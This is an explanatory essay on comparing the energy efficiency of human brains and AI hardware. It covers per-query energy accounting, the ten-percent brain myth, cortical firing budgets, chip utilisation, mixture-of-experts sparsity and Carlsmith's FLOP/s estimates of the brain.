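# Comparing the efficiency of human thought and machine computation

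## What an efficiency percentage has to specify

Efficiency is useful output divided by the resource spent to get it, such as the distance a car covers per litre of fuel. Engineers and neuroscientists compare brains with computers in the same way, usually with energy as the resource. The comparison has practical value because data centres need more and more electricity, and the brain is a working example of intelligence that uses very little energy.

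Two claims about the result seem to conflict. One is that the brain, running on about 20 watts, outperforms any computer. Advait Madhavan, who works on brain-inspired circuits at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this case in NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*. Madhavan writes that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^18 mathematical operations per second on 20 watts, while the Oak Ridge supercomputer Frontier needs 20 million watts to reach that rate. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) calls brains "by far the most energy efficient computing devices" known, and *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) draws the same contrast.

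Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, makes the opposing claim. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, on stage in India in February 2026, Altman set aside the energy used to train a model or a person and compared only the energy each then uses to answer one question. On that measure, he said, AI has "probably" caught up already.

Both can be right because Madhavan measures efficiency as arithmetic done per unit of energy, while Altman measures it as questions answered per unit of energy. Quantifying the difference requires a few units and some basic anatomy.

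### Units and parts

Physicists measure energy in joules and power, the rate of energy use, in watts. One watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used at one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules. Many comparisons of brains with chips are wrong because they confuse power with energy. A chip can draw more power than a brain and still use less energy if it runs for less time. At 500 watts, a chip uses 1,000 joules in two seconds, while a brain at 20 watts uses 1,200 joules in a minute.

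The brain's 20 watts come from food. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives its needs as about 400 kilocalories a day, which is 19 watts (at 4,184 joules per kilocalorie and 86,400 seconds per day). By the figures in *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy demands, an adult at rest consumes about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute. The brain uses 49 of those, about a fifth, though it makes up only 2% of the body's weight. The whole body runs on roughly 100 watts, the figure used in *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025). *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) uses 12 watts for the brain instead of 20, but this difference matters little compared with the ones that follow.

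About 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, do the brain's signalling. A neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse, when its inputs push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold. The spike travels to synapses, junctions where a signal, usually chemical, makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Many comparisons treat the arrival of one spike at one synapse, called a synaptic event, as the brain's basic operation. Neurons also use energy between spikes to run the pumps that keep sodium and potassium at different concentrations inside and outside the cell.

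The computers that run AI mostly do arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word on average. Developers first train the model by fitting its parameters to data, then run it on users' requests, which they call inference. Training takes far more computation than a single use of the model. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an image-recognition model that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and needs about 10^10, a billion times fewer, to classify one picture. Brains learn while they work,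 so they have no separate training and inference stages.

Now grant both claims in full, and suppose that a person takes five minutes to answer a question. The brain spends 20 × 300 = 6,000 joules and, at Madhavan's rate, performs 3 × 10^20 operations. Altman has put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh, or about 1,200 joules. A computer with Frontier's ratio of arithmetic to energy gets some 6 × 10^13 operations out of that. So the machine does a million times worse per operation and still answers for a fifth of the energy, because it performs about five million times fewer operations. (Madhavan's rate is itself soft. When a reader asked how anyone had measured it, Madhavan offered a range of 10^15 to 10^18 and described the calculations as back-of-the-envelope.)

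### Four things to name

Efficiencies such as operations per joule or answers per watt-hour have units, whereas a percentage compares two quantities in the same unit. One way to get a percentage is to divide a system's efficiency by a reference, either another system's efficiency or the best that physics allows. The alternative is to report utilisation, the share of a stated capacity in use at a given time. Capacity here means the most a system could deliver of a stated quantity under stated conditions. The old saying that people use only a few percent of their brains is a statement about utilisation, and it is neither true nor false until someone specifies the capacity.

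Anyone who reports an efficiency percentage has to specify the output, the resource or maximum it is divided by, which uses of resources are counted, and the task, including the standard of quality a result must meet.

Two recent calculations show how much an efficiency percentage depends on which output is counted. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, put the brain's energy efficiency at up to 79% of the Landauer limit, which is the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, find that a neuron computes 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than the best possible, an efficiency of 0.000001%. Levy and Calvert count the bits that a neuron computes, while Ma and Guo count the bits that simulated balls of neurons could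 handle, estimated from the number of distinct repeating voltage patterns they can settle into. The 79% therefore describes a model's capacity, and nobody has measured that efficiency in a brain.

The denominator of an efficiency ratio can be energy, time or money, but power alone is not enough. Olin-Ammentorp objects to the usual contrast between a 20-watt brain and a processor that draws hundreds of watts because it ignores how much each gets done in a second. Several language models use less energy per word than a person talking.

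Published energy figures for AI differ in their accounting boundary, meaning what they count, and this difference is the easiest to miss. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the median text request to Google's Gemini assistant at 0.24 Wh. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the accompanying processors and memory 0.06, idle reserve machines 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. When the same team counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, it got 0.10 Wh. Both figures leave out training, the network outside the data centre and the user's own device. Such omissions are normal. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 132 published energy values for AI tasks and found that 127 count the AI chips, one fully counts idle machines, and none of those that report energy per task counts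 hardware manufacture. Altman gave no boundary for his figure of 0.34 Wh. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) also excludes training, hardware manufacture and users' devices, but it states these exclusions.

The same problem arises with people. We can count the energy used by the brain or by the whole body, and either all of that energy or only the part that thinking adds. The last choice matters a lot because, according to *The restless brain* (Raichle, 2015), a task often adds less than 5% to the brain's resting energy use. Olin-Ammentorp counts the full 20 watts, arguing that the brain's upkeep is not optional. That seems right for measuring the energy it takes to have a thinker at all, but wrong for measuring the energy that one more thought adds when someone is already awake. Whether to count the energy used by Google's idle machines is the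 same question.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) prove in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that if a machine starts with blank memory and the energy used to blank it isn't counted, the heat released while storing information can in principle be arbitrarily close to zero. The machine's bits per joule then grow without limit. To prevent this, they include the preparation of the memory within the system boundary.

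The percentage also has to specify the task, because "one use of AI" can mean tasks that need very different amounts of energy. Bahi's reference values are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 4.7 Wh for an answer from a reasoning model (one that generates long intermediate working first) and 150 Wh for a job handed to a coding agent. Quality mostly goes unrecorded. Bahi defines a short chat answer by its length, about 250 to 500 tokens, so a wrong answer counts the same as a right one.

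In an example that combines the four, a person spends five minutes on a question and answers in 100 words, while a model takes ten seconds and writes 300. The times and lengths are invented, and the energy figures are the ones above.

| What goes into the comparison | Person | Model | Model's cost as a share of the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain energy per answer | 1.7 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 20% |
| Different output: energy per word | 60 J | 4 J | 7% |
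| Different resource: time per answer | 300 s | 10 s | 3% |
| Different boundary: the person's whole body | 8.3 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 4% |
| Different boundary: only the energy that thinking adds, at 5% | 0.08 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 400% |
| Different task: the model needs a reasoning answer, the person still five minutes | 1.7 Wh | 4.7 Wh | 280% |

No row contains a mistake. Takahashi and Hayashi conclude that anyone who publishes such a ratio should also state its conventions, including how long the measurement ran and whether the system returned to its starting state, and should treat the number as relative to one benchmark.

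### Why thinking has no joule

Mechanical engineers avoid most of this trouble. Work in physics is force times distance, so it can be added up and compared across machines. Pulling a cart 100 metres against 300 newtons of drag takes 30,000 joules, whoever or whatever pulls it, and the next 100 metres take another 30,000. The energy in fuel is also measured in joules, so an ox that burns 120,000 joules of feed over the first 100 metres is 25% efficient, though someone still has to decide whether to count its resting metabolism.

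Stiefel and Coggan argue that the least energy a superintelligent machine would need does not depend on its design, just as an ox and a car must do the same work to pull the same cart. This argument requires a unit of thought that applies to both brains and machines, and they do not have one. They concede that rating a brain in FLOP/s may be "a mismeasurement" and propose a search for a biological counterpart, the "bioflop". Chiel and colleagues, including Coggan, still called the bioflop hypothetical in 2026 and expected it to be hard to define, because nerve tissue computes with continuously varying quantities.

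Finding the bioflop would not settle the matter, because operations are an input to thinking rather than its output. Someone who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time performs 99 additions, while someone who knows the formula multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, but a measure that treats operations as output would rank the slow method as more productive. Results also don't add up the way metres of hauling do. Proving the same theorem twice still gives one theorem, and Stiefel and Coggan note that ten people working together do not produce ten times what one does.

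Energy use is no better as a measure of cognitive work. Decades of measurements summarised in *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* confirm that physical exertion tracks energy use closely, but researchers still dispute how closely mental effort does. In *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026) measured glucose inside the neurons of behaving mice and found that a task took significantly less fuel once the animals had learned it. If fuel use measured cognitive work, a trained mouse would be doing less of it than an untrained one on the same task.

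### What a common measure would need

A measure that puts people and machines on one scale must have a meaning for both. Counting neural spikes fails this requirement because an ordinary processor doesn't produce any.

The measure must also not depend on how either system works inside. Carlsmith's estimates for the brain show how hard this is. He estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to match the brain's performance, without assuming that the brain does arithmetic. This gives a figure in FLOP/s for both brain and computer, but the brain's figure depends on the method used to imitate it, so a better program could lower the figure without any change in the brain.

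Finally, it must track what the person or machine achieves. Takahashi and Hayashi propose counting the bits of structure about its surroundings that a system comes to store per joule. In principle, this measure could apply to a mouse, a person or a robot. They acknowledge, though, that a system can store a great deal and still fail at its goals. Counting finished tasks avoids this problem but requires a separate scale for every task, because nobody knows how many translated pages equal one proof.

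## How much of the brain, or of a chip, is active at once

Utilisation compares a brain or a chip with its own maximum, so it can be measured without a common unit of thought. The best-known figure of this kind, that people use ten percent of their brains, is false in its usual sense. However, some measurements of the brain do give very small percentages, as do some measurements of the chips and models behind AI.

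### The ten-percent myth

The American psychologist William James seems to have started the idea, though without the 10 per cent figure. In the 1890s James and a colleague, Boris Sidis, held that people have reserves of mental energy they seldom use, and James told lecture audiences that most people realise only a fraction of their potential. Self-help writers later added the figure. The 1929 *World Almanac* printed it, and in 1936 the broadcaster Lowell Thomas credited it to James in the foreword to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Brain research may also have contributed to the belief. Discover's *10% Myth, 1% Fact?* reports that researchers gave the name "silent cortex" to the nine-tenths of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, that stayed quiet during tasks such as walking and smelling. Those regions become active when people make decisions or recall memories.

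James was comparing what people achieve with what they might achieve. The popular version is about how much of the brain's tissue works, which researchers can test, and the evidence contradicts it. Neurologists know of almost no region that can be destroyed without some loss of ability. If nine-tenths of the brain were idle, most small injuries would do no harm. Scans also show activity in every region, even during sleep. Finally, the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, and large heads make birth dangerous, so if most of the brain were useless, natural selection would have favoured people with smaller brains.

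People who believe that we use only a small part of the brain sometimes cite a student at Sheffield University whose cortex looked extremely thin on scans because of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The student had an IQ of 126 and a mathematics degree. Later reviewers argued that the fluid had compressed the tissue without destroying it.

All this shows that every region works, but not that every neuron works at the same moment. Scans are too coarse to show whether they do. A scanner that divides the brain into cubes 4 millimetres wide, a common size, averages the activity of about 2.5 million cortical neurons in each cube.

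### How many neurons can fire at once

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) used the brain's energy supply to estimate how much of the brain is active at once. Lennie measured energy in molecules of ATP, which cells make from food and break down to release energy.

The human cortex uses enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute. Roughly half of them drive the pumps that move sodium and potassium back across cell membranes. Most of that half maintains the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 molecules a minute to undo the ion movements that spikes cause. Each spike, including the signals it sets off at thousands of synapses, requires 2.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules. Across the cortex's 19 billion neurons, the supply therefore supports an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one every six seconds.

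Neurons that are busy with a task fire much faster than the average of 0.16 spikes a second, up to 100 a second in monkeys. Lennie takes 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. That is about 312 times the average, so only one cortical neuron in 312, or 0.3%, can signal strongly at any moment, and only if all the others are silent. Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* puts the maximum at 1%.

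Activity far above this level would take more energy than the body could supply. If its neurons averaged 13 spikes a second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole body normally does. At 100 spikes a second, it would use 79 times its normal amount. Lennie attributes 44% of the brain's energy use to the cortex, so in a 20-watt brain, the cortex would use about 700 watts at that rate.

The 0.3% could be too low. When Lennie chose every uncertain value so that spikes needed less energy or more energy was available, the average rose to 0.94 spikes a second, which would let one neuron in 53 signal strongly. A newer energy budget also suggests a higher share. Lennie attributed only 13% of the cortex's energy to spikes and their effects, while *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that signalling takes about 70% of the energy used by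 grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most synapses. If all of that 70% went on spikes, and each spike used as much energy as Lennie estimated, one neuron in 58 could signal strongly.

Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* gives a much higher average firing rate, 4 spikes a second. That seems too high for the whole human cortex, because even on Lennie's most generous assumptions, a rate above 3.1 spikes a second would use more energy than the entire brain does. A fair range for the share of cortical neurons active at once is therefore 0.3% to 2%, though single areas can exceed it for a while. Lennie estimates that between one in 63 and one in 25 neurons in the visual cortex is active when a person looks at a flickering pattern, based on the extra glucose the area uses.

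A larger share of neurons can be active at once in rats than in people, so this share is not a good measure of mental ability. A human spike takes 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's, because human neurons are larger and have more synapses, yet a gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose. Similar calculations for rats give around five spikes per neuron per second, enough for one neuron in ten to signal strongly.

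### Why most neurons stay silent

A silent neuron still carries information, because what a group of neurons represents depends on which of them fire. A group of 100 neurons can form 161,700 patterns if exactly three fire at a time, but only one if all of them must fire. With only one pattern, the group can't distinguish one thing from another.

Information theory makes this precise. Suppose that in some short interval each neuron fires with probability p, independently of the others. Each neuron then conveys on average

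H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

A neuron that either fires or stays silent conveys the most information, 1 bit, when its probability of firing, p, is 50%, so a designer who cared only about information would have half the neurons firing at any time. Levy and Baxter (1996) showed in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* that the codes that can represent the most are generally not the ones that represent the most per unit of energy. To get the most from each unit of energy, neurons should fire less often the more energy firing takes.

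By Lennie's numbers, ten spikes in 200 milliseconds take more than 100 times the energy that a neuron needs to hold its resting voltage over the same period. Suppose, then, that a silent neuron uses 1 unit of energy and a firing neuron uses 100. The average energy use per neuron is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 100, or 1 + 99p. Dividing H(p) by this average gives bits per unit of energy.

| Share of neurons firing (p) | Bits per neuron | Energy per neuron | Bits per unit of energy |
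|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32% (one in 312) | 0.031 | 1.3 | 0.024 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 2.0 | 0.041 |
| 3.3% | 0.209 | 4.3 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 10.9 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 1 | 50.5 | 0.020 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Neurons convey the most information per unit of energy when about 3.3% of them are active at once, 2.5 times as much as when half are. Any share from 2% to 6% comes within a few percent of that peak. With 1,000 units of energy, one could run 20 neurons that fire half the time and get 20 bits, or 234 neurons that fire 3.3% of the time and get 49 bits.

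The cortex as a whole is below the optimum, at about half the peak value if Lennie's figure of one in 312 is right. Lennie's explanation is that active regions may well run near 3%, but the energy supply allows only about a tenth of the cortex to do so at once. Lennie also suggests that this limit is one reason people need attention, the ability to favour some inputs over others.

The model ignores that real neurons do not fire independently and that synapses often fail to pass a spike on. It also measures information in bits, which is not a measure of thought. But Levy and Baxter found the same tendency in neurons whose output varies by degrees, and another model that Lennie cites puts the optimal share of neurons active at once between 1% and 4%. The main conclusion, that most neurons should be silent most of the time, does not depend on the exact numbers.

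Single neurons show the same trade-off over time. Quanta Magazine reports that a neuron can fire at most about 500 times a second, but would convey the most information at 250 and the most information per unit of energy at a rate below 10. Even if the average neuron does fire 4 times a second, that is 0.8% of its maximum rate, 1.6% of its most informative rate and at least 40% of its most energy-efficient rate. Only the last percentage compares the neuron's firing with a rate the brain could sustain.

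During an epileptic seizure, large numbers of neurons fire together, which causes convulsions or a lapse of awareness. This firing uses a great deal of energy without producing any extra thought.

### What a hard task adds

The share of neurons firing is often confused with the percentage by which thinking raises the brain's energy use. Jamadar and colleagues state that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during goal-directed thinking than at rest. Quanta Magazine presents this figure as the result of a new analysis, but they take it from an earlier review, *Two views of brain function* (Raichle, 2010).

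Researchers cannot easily measure ATP inside a living human brain, so they measure what goes into making it. For positron emission tomography (PET), they inject a radioactive compound similar to glucose. Cells absorb it as they would glucose but cannot break it down past the first step, so it collects where cells are using the most fuel, and a scanner detects it. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen. When an area becomes active, its blood flow rises by more than its oxygen use, so the blood there holds more oxygen, which changes the magnetic signal. fMRI shows where activity has changed but doesn't measure energy use in joules. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (Larios, Sullere and Gu, 2025), blood flow is also an imprecise guide to activity, because it increases in less active neighbouring tissue too, and the increase is not proportional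 to the activity.

Estimates of how much more energy an active brain region uses depend as much on whether researchers measure glucose or oxygen as on which scanner they use. Fox, Raichle and colleagues found in *Nonoxidative glucose consumption during focal physiologic neural activity* (1988) that stimulation raised glucose uptake in the active part of the brain by 51% and blood flow by 50%, but oxygen use by only 5%. A glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP if the cell burns it fully with oxygen, but only 2 if the cell breaks it down without oxygen. The energy released must therefore have risen by far less than 51%.

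The oldest good measurement of the whole brain found that, on average, it used no more oxygen during mental arithmetic than at rest. In *The Effect of Mental Arithmetic on Cerebral Circulation and Metabolism*, Sokoloff, Mangold and colleagues (1955) gave young men a stream of sums to do in their heads and calculated the brain's oxygen use from its blood flow and the oxygen content of the blood. Recordings of brain waves showed that the subjects were concentrating. Sokoloff and colleagues suggested that thinking might need no extra energy, or that the brain might have used its energy more efficiently. They also suggested that busier areas might have balanced quieter ones, or that the change might have been too small for a crude method to detect.

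Sokoloff and colleagues' subjects were also nervous, and some apologised in advance for how badly they would do. Even at rest, their brains used 4.0 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams a minute, compared with 3.3 in a separate group of volunteers. The researchers suspected that anxiety caused the difference. If so, anxiety about the arithmetic raised the brain's energy use more than the arithmetic itself did, and the resting measurement was too high to serve as a baseline.

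In *Task-evoked deactivations*, Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a modern version with PET on 22 healthy adults with an average age of 73. Pressing a button whenever a pattern appeared raised the whole brain's glucose use by 2.6% on average. Completing words from their first three letters, which is harder, raised it by 8.0%. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include zero, and the second extends up to 19%. The 8.0% figure may understate the effect, because participants did the task for only the first half of each hour-long scan. That half supplies about two-thirds of the PET signal, so a full hour of word completion might have added about 12%. But participants rested and worked on different days, and Blazey and colleagues think part of the rise could come from general alertness.

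A reasonable round estimate is that hard thinking raises the brain's power use by 5%, though the increase could be close to zero or somewhat above 10%. For a 20-watt brain, 5% is 1 watt. Eight hours of hard thinking would then use an extra 7 kilocalories, the energy in less than two grams of sugar.

A hard task that adds only 5%, or about 1 watt, to the brain's energy use could increase its signalling by much more than 5%, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the brain's activity is thinking. On Lennie's figures, the cortex uses a little over 1 watt for spikes and their effects, so the extra watt could nearly double the number of spikes if it all went there. If signalling instead takes 70% of the cortex's energy, the same watt would add about 16%.

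### What the resting brain uses energy for

In the rest condition of these experiments, a person lies in a scanner with nothing to do, but their brain is still quite active. In the energy budget that Jamadar and colleagues use, grey matter uses about half of its energy to pass signals across synapses, 9% for spikes, 20% to hold neurons at their resting voltage and 11% for general cell maintenance. White matter, the bundles of long fibres that link distant regions, uses 58% of its energy to maintain resting voltage and only 18% for signalling.

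Other accounts divide the total differently. Quanta Magazine says that maintaining membrane voltages takes at least half of the whole brain's energy, which fits the white matter but not the grey. In *The restless brain*, Raichle cites estimates that signalling uses 60 to 80% of the total, but warns that they leave out some cell types and probably underestimate the energy used to replace worn-out proteins. A neuron must continually replace the molecules that form its channels and receptors, because they last between minutes and weeks while the neuron lasts for decades.

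The purpose of all the signalling at rest is less clear. Some of it accompanies the daydreaming, planning and remembering that people do while resting, but these can't fully explain it, because the same coordinated patterns of activity persist in sleep and under anaesthesia. Jamadar and colleagues mention strengthening memories as a possible purpose. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the neuroscientist Jordan Theriault speculates that the brain uses most of the energy to predict what the body will need next.

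Background activity may also keep the brain ready to respond. Jamadar and colleagues describe an argument that a brain with much sparser activity would save energy but start new tasks slowly. Google keeps idle machines in reserve for a similar reason.

### How busy AI chips are

Capacity is easier to define for a chip because the manufacturer publishes it. Nvidia rates its H100, which developers used to train many of the large models of 2023 and 2024, at 989 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, on up to 16,000 of these chips, each chip achieved about 400 trillion FLOP/s, so utilisation was 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of training. For much of the remaining time, the arithmetic circuits sat idle until numbers arrived from memory or from other chips. Developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish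 their utilisation.

The percentage depends on definitions. Google reported 46% for training its PaLM model in 2022, counting only the arithmetic that the model required. The figure rises to 58% if it includes results that the chips calculated twice to avoid storing them. Nvidia also advertises a second peak speed for the H100, twice the standard one, which applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern. Measured against that peak, Meta reached about 20%. In Nvidia's monitoring software, utilisation means the share of time in which the chip is running any program, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data can show 100%.

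Running a finished model gives a much wider range. To write one token, the chip reads each parameter it needs from memory and does about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, which limits it to about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s when it writes for a single user, or 0.3% of its peak. Nvidia's newer B200 reads and calculates faster by almost the same factor, so it reaches about 0.4%.

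Providers use a larger share of a chip's capacity by serving many users at once, because each reading of the parameters then serves all of them. Processing a prompt also uses a much larger share than writing an answer, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. Google reported 76% in 2022 for PaLM processing prompts in large batches.

Many recent models are also designed to leave most of their parameters unused at each step. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token, or 3.2%. In each layer that has experts, the router selects 8 out of 384. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671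 billion parameters per token, or 5.5%.

These shares are close to the 3.3% from the neural calculation, but that is a coincidence. The neural figure follows from how much more energy a firing neuron uses than a silent one. Designers of mixture-of-experts models choose their shares by trading off arithmetic against memory and testing what works. In both cases, though, one reason to keep most parts inactive is that storing an unused part takes few resources compared with using it.

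Llama 3.1's largest model has no experts, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, a utilisation of 100%. Kimi K2 does better on most standard tests with a thirteenth as many active parameters. Better data and training methods explain some of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, but it does show that a model with a low share of active parameters isn't necessarily weak.

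### Whether the inactive part is spare

Some of a chip's unused capacity is spare throughput. If engineers raised Meta's chip utilization during training from 40% to 80%, the same training would take half the time. A chip that runs at 0.3% of its peak while generating text for one user could serve many more users. The faster training would produce the same model, and answers could improve only if someone used the freed capacity for something else, such as training a larger model or letting the existing one reason for longer.

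Over a long text, a model's router sends tokens to different experts, and developers train the router to spread the work, so a parameter that is idle for one token may be essential for another. Switching on all 384 experts at once would multiply the arithmetic many times over, and developers have not trained the model to combine them all.

Removing a part is a better test of whether it is spare than the 3.2% figure is. Researchers at the chip company Cerebras reported in 2025 that they could delete half of Kimi K2's experts with almost no loss on coding tasks, so many of the experts appear to be spare, at least for coding. The equivalent evidence for brains comes from injuries, and it suggests less spare capacity, since damage nearly anywhere has some effect.

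A person also cannot gain ability by making more neurons fire. The brain's energy supply would not support the extra firing for long, and once more than a few percent of neurons were active, their firing patterns would carry less information per unit of energy. Learning can even lower energy use, as it did in the mice that Xue and colleagues trained. James's original remark, that most people could develop their abilities much further, may well be true, but counting active neurons cannot test it because it is about what people could learn.

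## Counting the brain's operations per second

A count of active neurons leaves out how much work each one does. Researchers who compare that work with a computer's usually express it in FLOP/s, the unit manufacturers use to rate their chips. For a brain, the figure means how much arithmetic per second a computer would have to perform to do the same job.

Most published estimates multiply the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second and by the FLOPs needed to simulate one spike's effect at a synapse. Carlsmith gives the fullest version, which he calls the mechanistic method. He reasons that processes inside a brain cell can affect a person's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

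### From synapses to FLOP/s

The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that a spike reaches each of them 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. He relies mainly on Lennie's energy budget, which gave 0.16 spikes a second for the cortex and 0.94 on the most generous assumptions. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire. Multiplying the number of synapses by the spike rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second.

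Simulating one event could take as little as one FLOP. An arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which a program can imitate with a single addition. Most of the estimates that Carlsmith cites put the information in a synapse's strength at about 5 bits or less, so he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, compared with the 32-bit numbers of a standard FLOP.

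Real synapses are messier. The channels that a spike opens close again over some 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOPs to follow that rise and fall. Carlsmith allows 100 FLOPs, which covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves room for mechanisms that nobody has worked out yet. The low and high estimates are then:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

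10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 10^17 FLOP/s

Both estimates assume that the program does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, this takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update, which raises the low estimate ten-thousandfold although the brain's activity is the same. Carlsmith thinks the brain's performance doesn't depend on these idle updates and that removing them is a problem for engineers.

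### Firing, dendrites and learning

The program must also work out when each neuron fires, which may require updating the neuron's voltage a thousand times a second or more. A synapse receives a spike about once a second at most, but the brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, so the total number of voltage updates is roughly equal to the total number of spikes that synapses receive. The number of operations the neurons add then depends on how detailed the program's neuron model is.

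| Model of a neuron | Arithmetic | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a common unit in AI networks, which passes on its total input if that is positive and otherwise gives zero | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many known firing patterns | 13 FLOPs every 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane | 120 FLOPs every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

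Carlsmith thinks that running Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every neuron would be more detailed than necessary, so he estimates that firing takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. His range for synapses is the same, partly because he started from one FLOP per synaptic event and asked what 10 or 100 times as many FLOPs would cover, so neither range confirms the other.

A neuron receives most of its input through dendrites, fibres that branch like a tree. Dendrites can combine signals before passing them on, which simple models leave out. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs and deciding the output takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and use 10 FLOPs to transform the result before the cell body combines them, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree can't have more junctions where signals are combined and transformed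 than it has inputs, so in this model branching could multiply the total by at most about 11.

That result depends on counting an addition for every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts additions only when spikes arrive, which happens much less often. If a program also had to recalculate 100 or 1,000 dendritic branches every millisecond, the total could rise by the same factor. He considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation is needed to model firing.

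Learning requires further computation because experience changes the strength of synapses. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. The method that trains most AI models roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Other changes are too slow to matter much. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5% of the small spines on which synapses sit disappeared and formed over two weeks. Carlsmith estimates that learning takes at most 100 FLOPs per synaptic event, though some of the experts he interviewed were open to much more. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

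Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the fluid between cells, or the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Most of these signals are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith also defers to most neuroscientists, who treat these signals as secondary, but he admits that their priorities may reflect what their instruments can measure.

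Adding the estimates for synapses, firing and learning gives 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 10^13 to 10^17, since a factor of three is small compared with the 10,000-fold width of the range.

### What "enough" means

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%. These are his personal judgements after talking to more than 30 experts. He warns that the experts were not a representative sample and that the way he found them probably skewed it towards low estimates.

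An H100 chip is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15. But Carlsmith's estimate of how much is enough assumes that the right software exists, though it may be very hard to create, and that memory and data transfer don't limit the arithmetic. The H100 holds 80 billion bytes, far less than the 59 to 590 trillion that Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's synapses store, at 4.7 bits per synapse.

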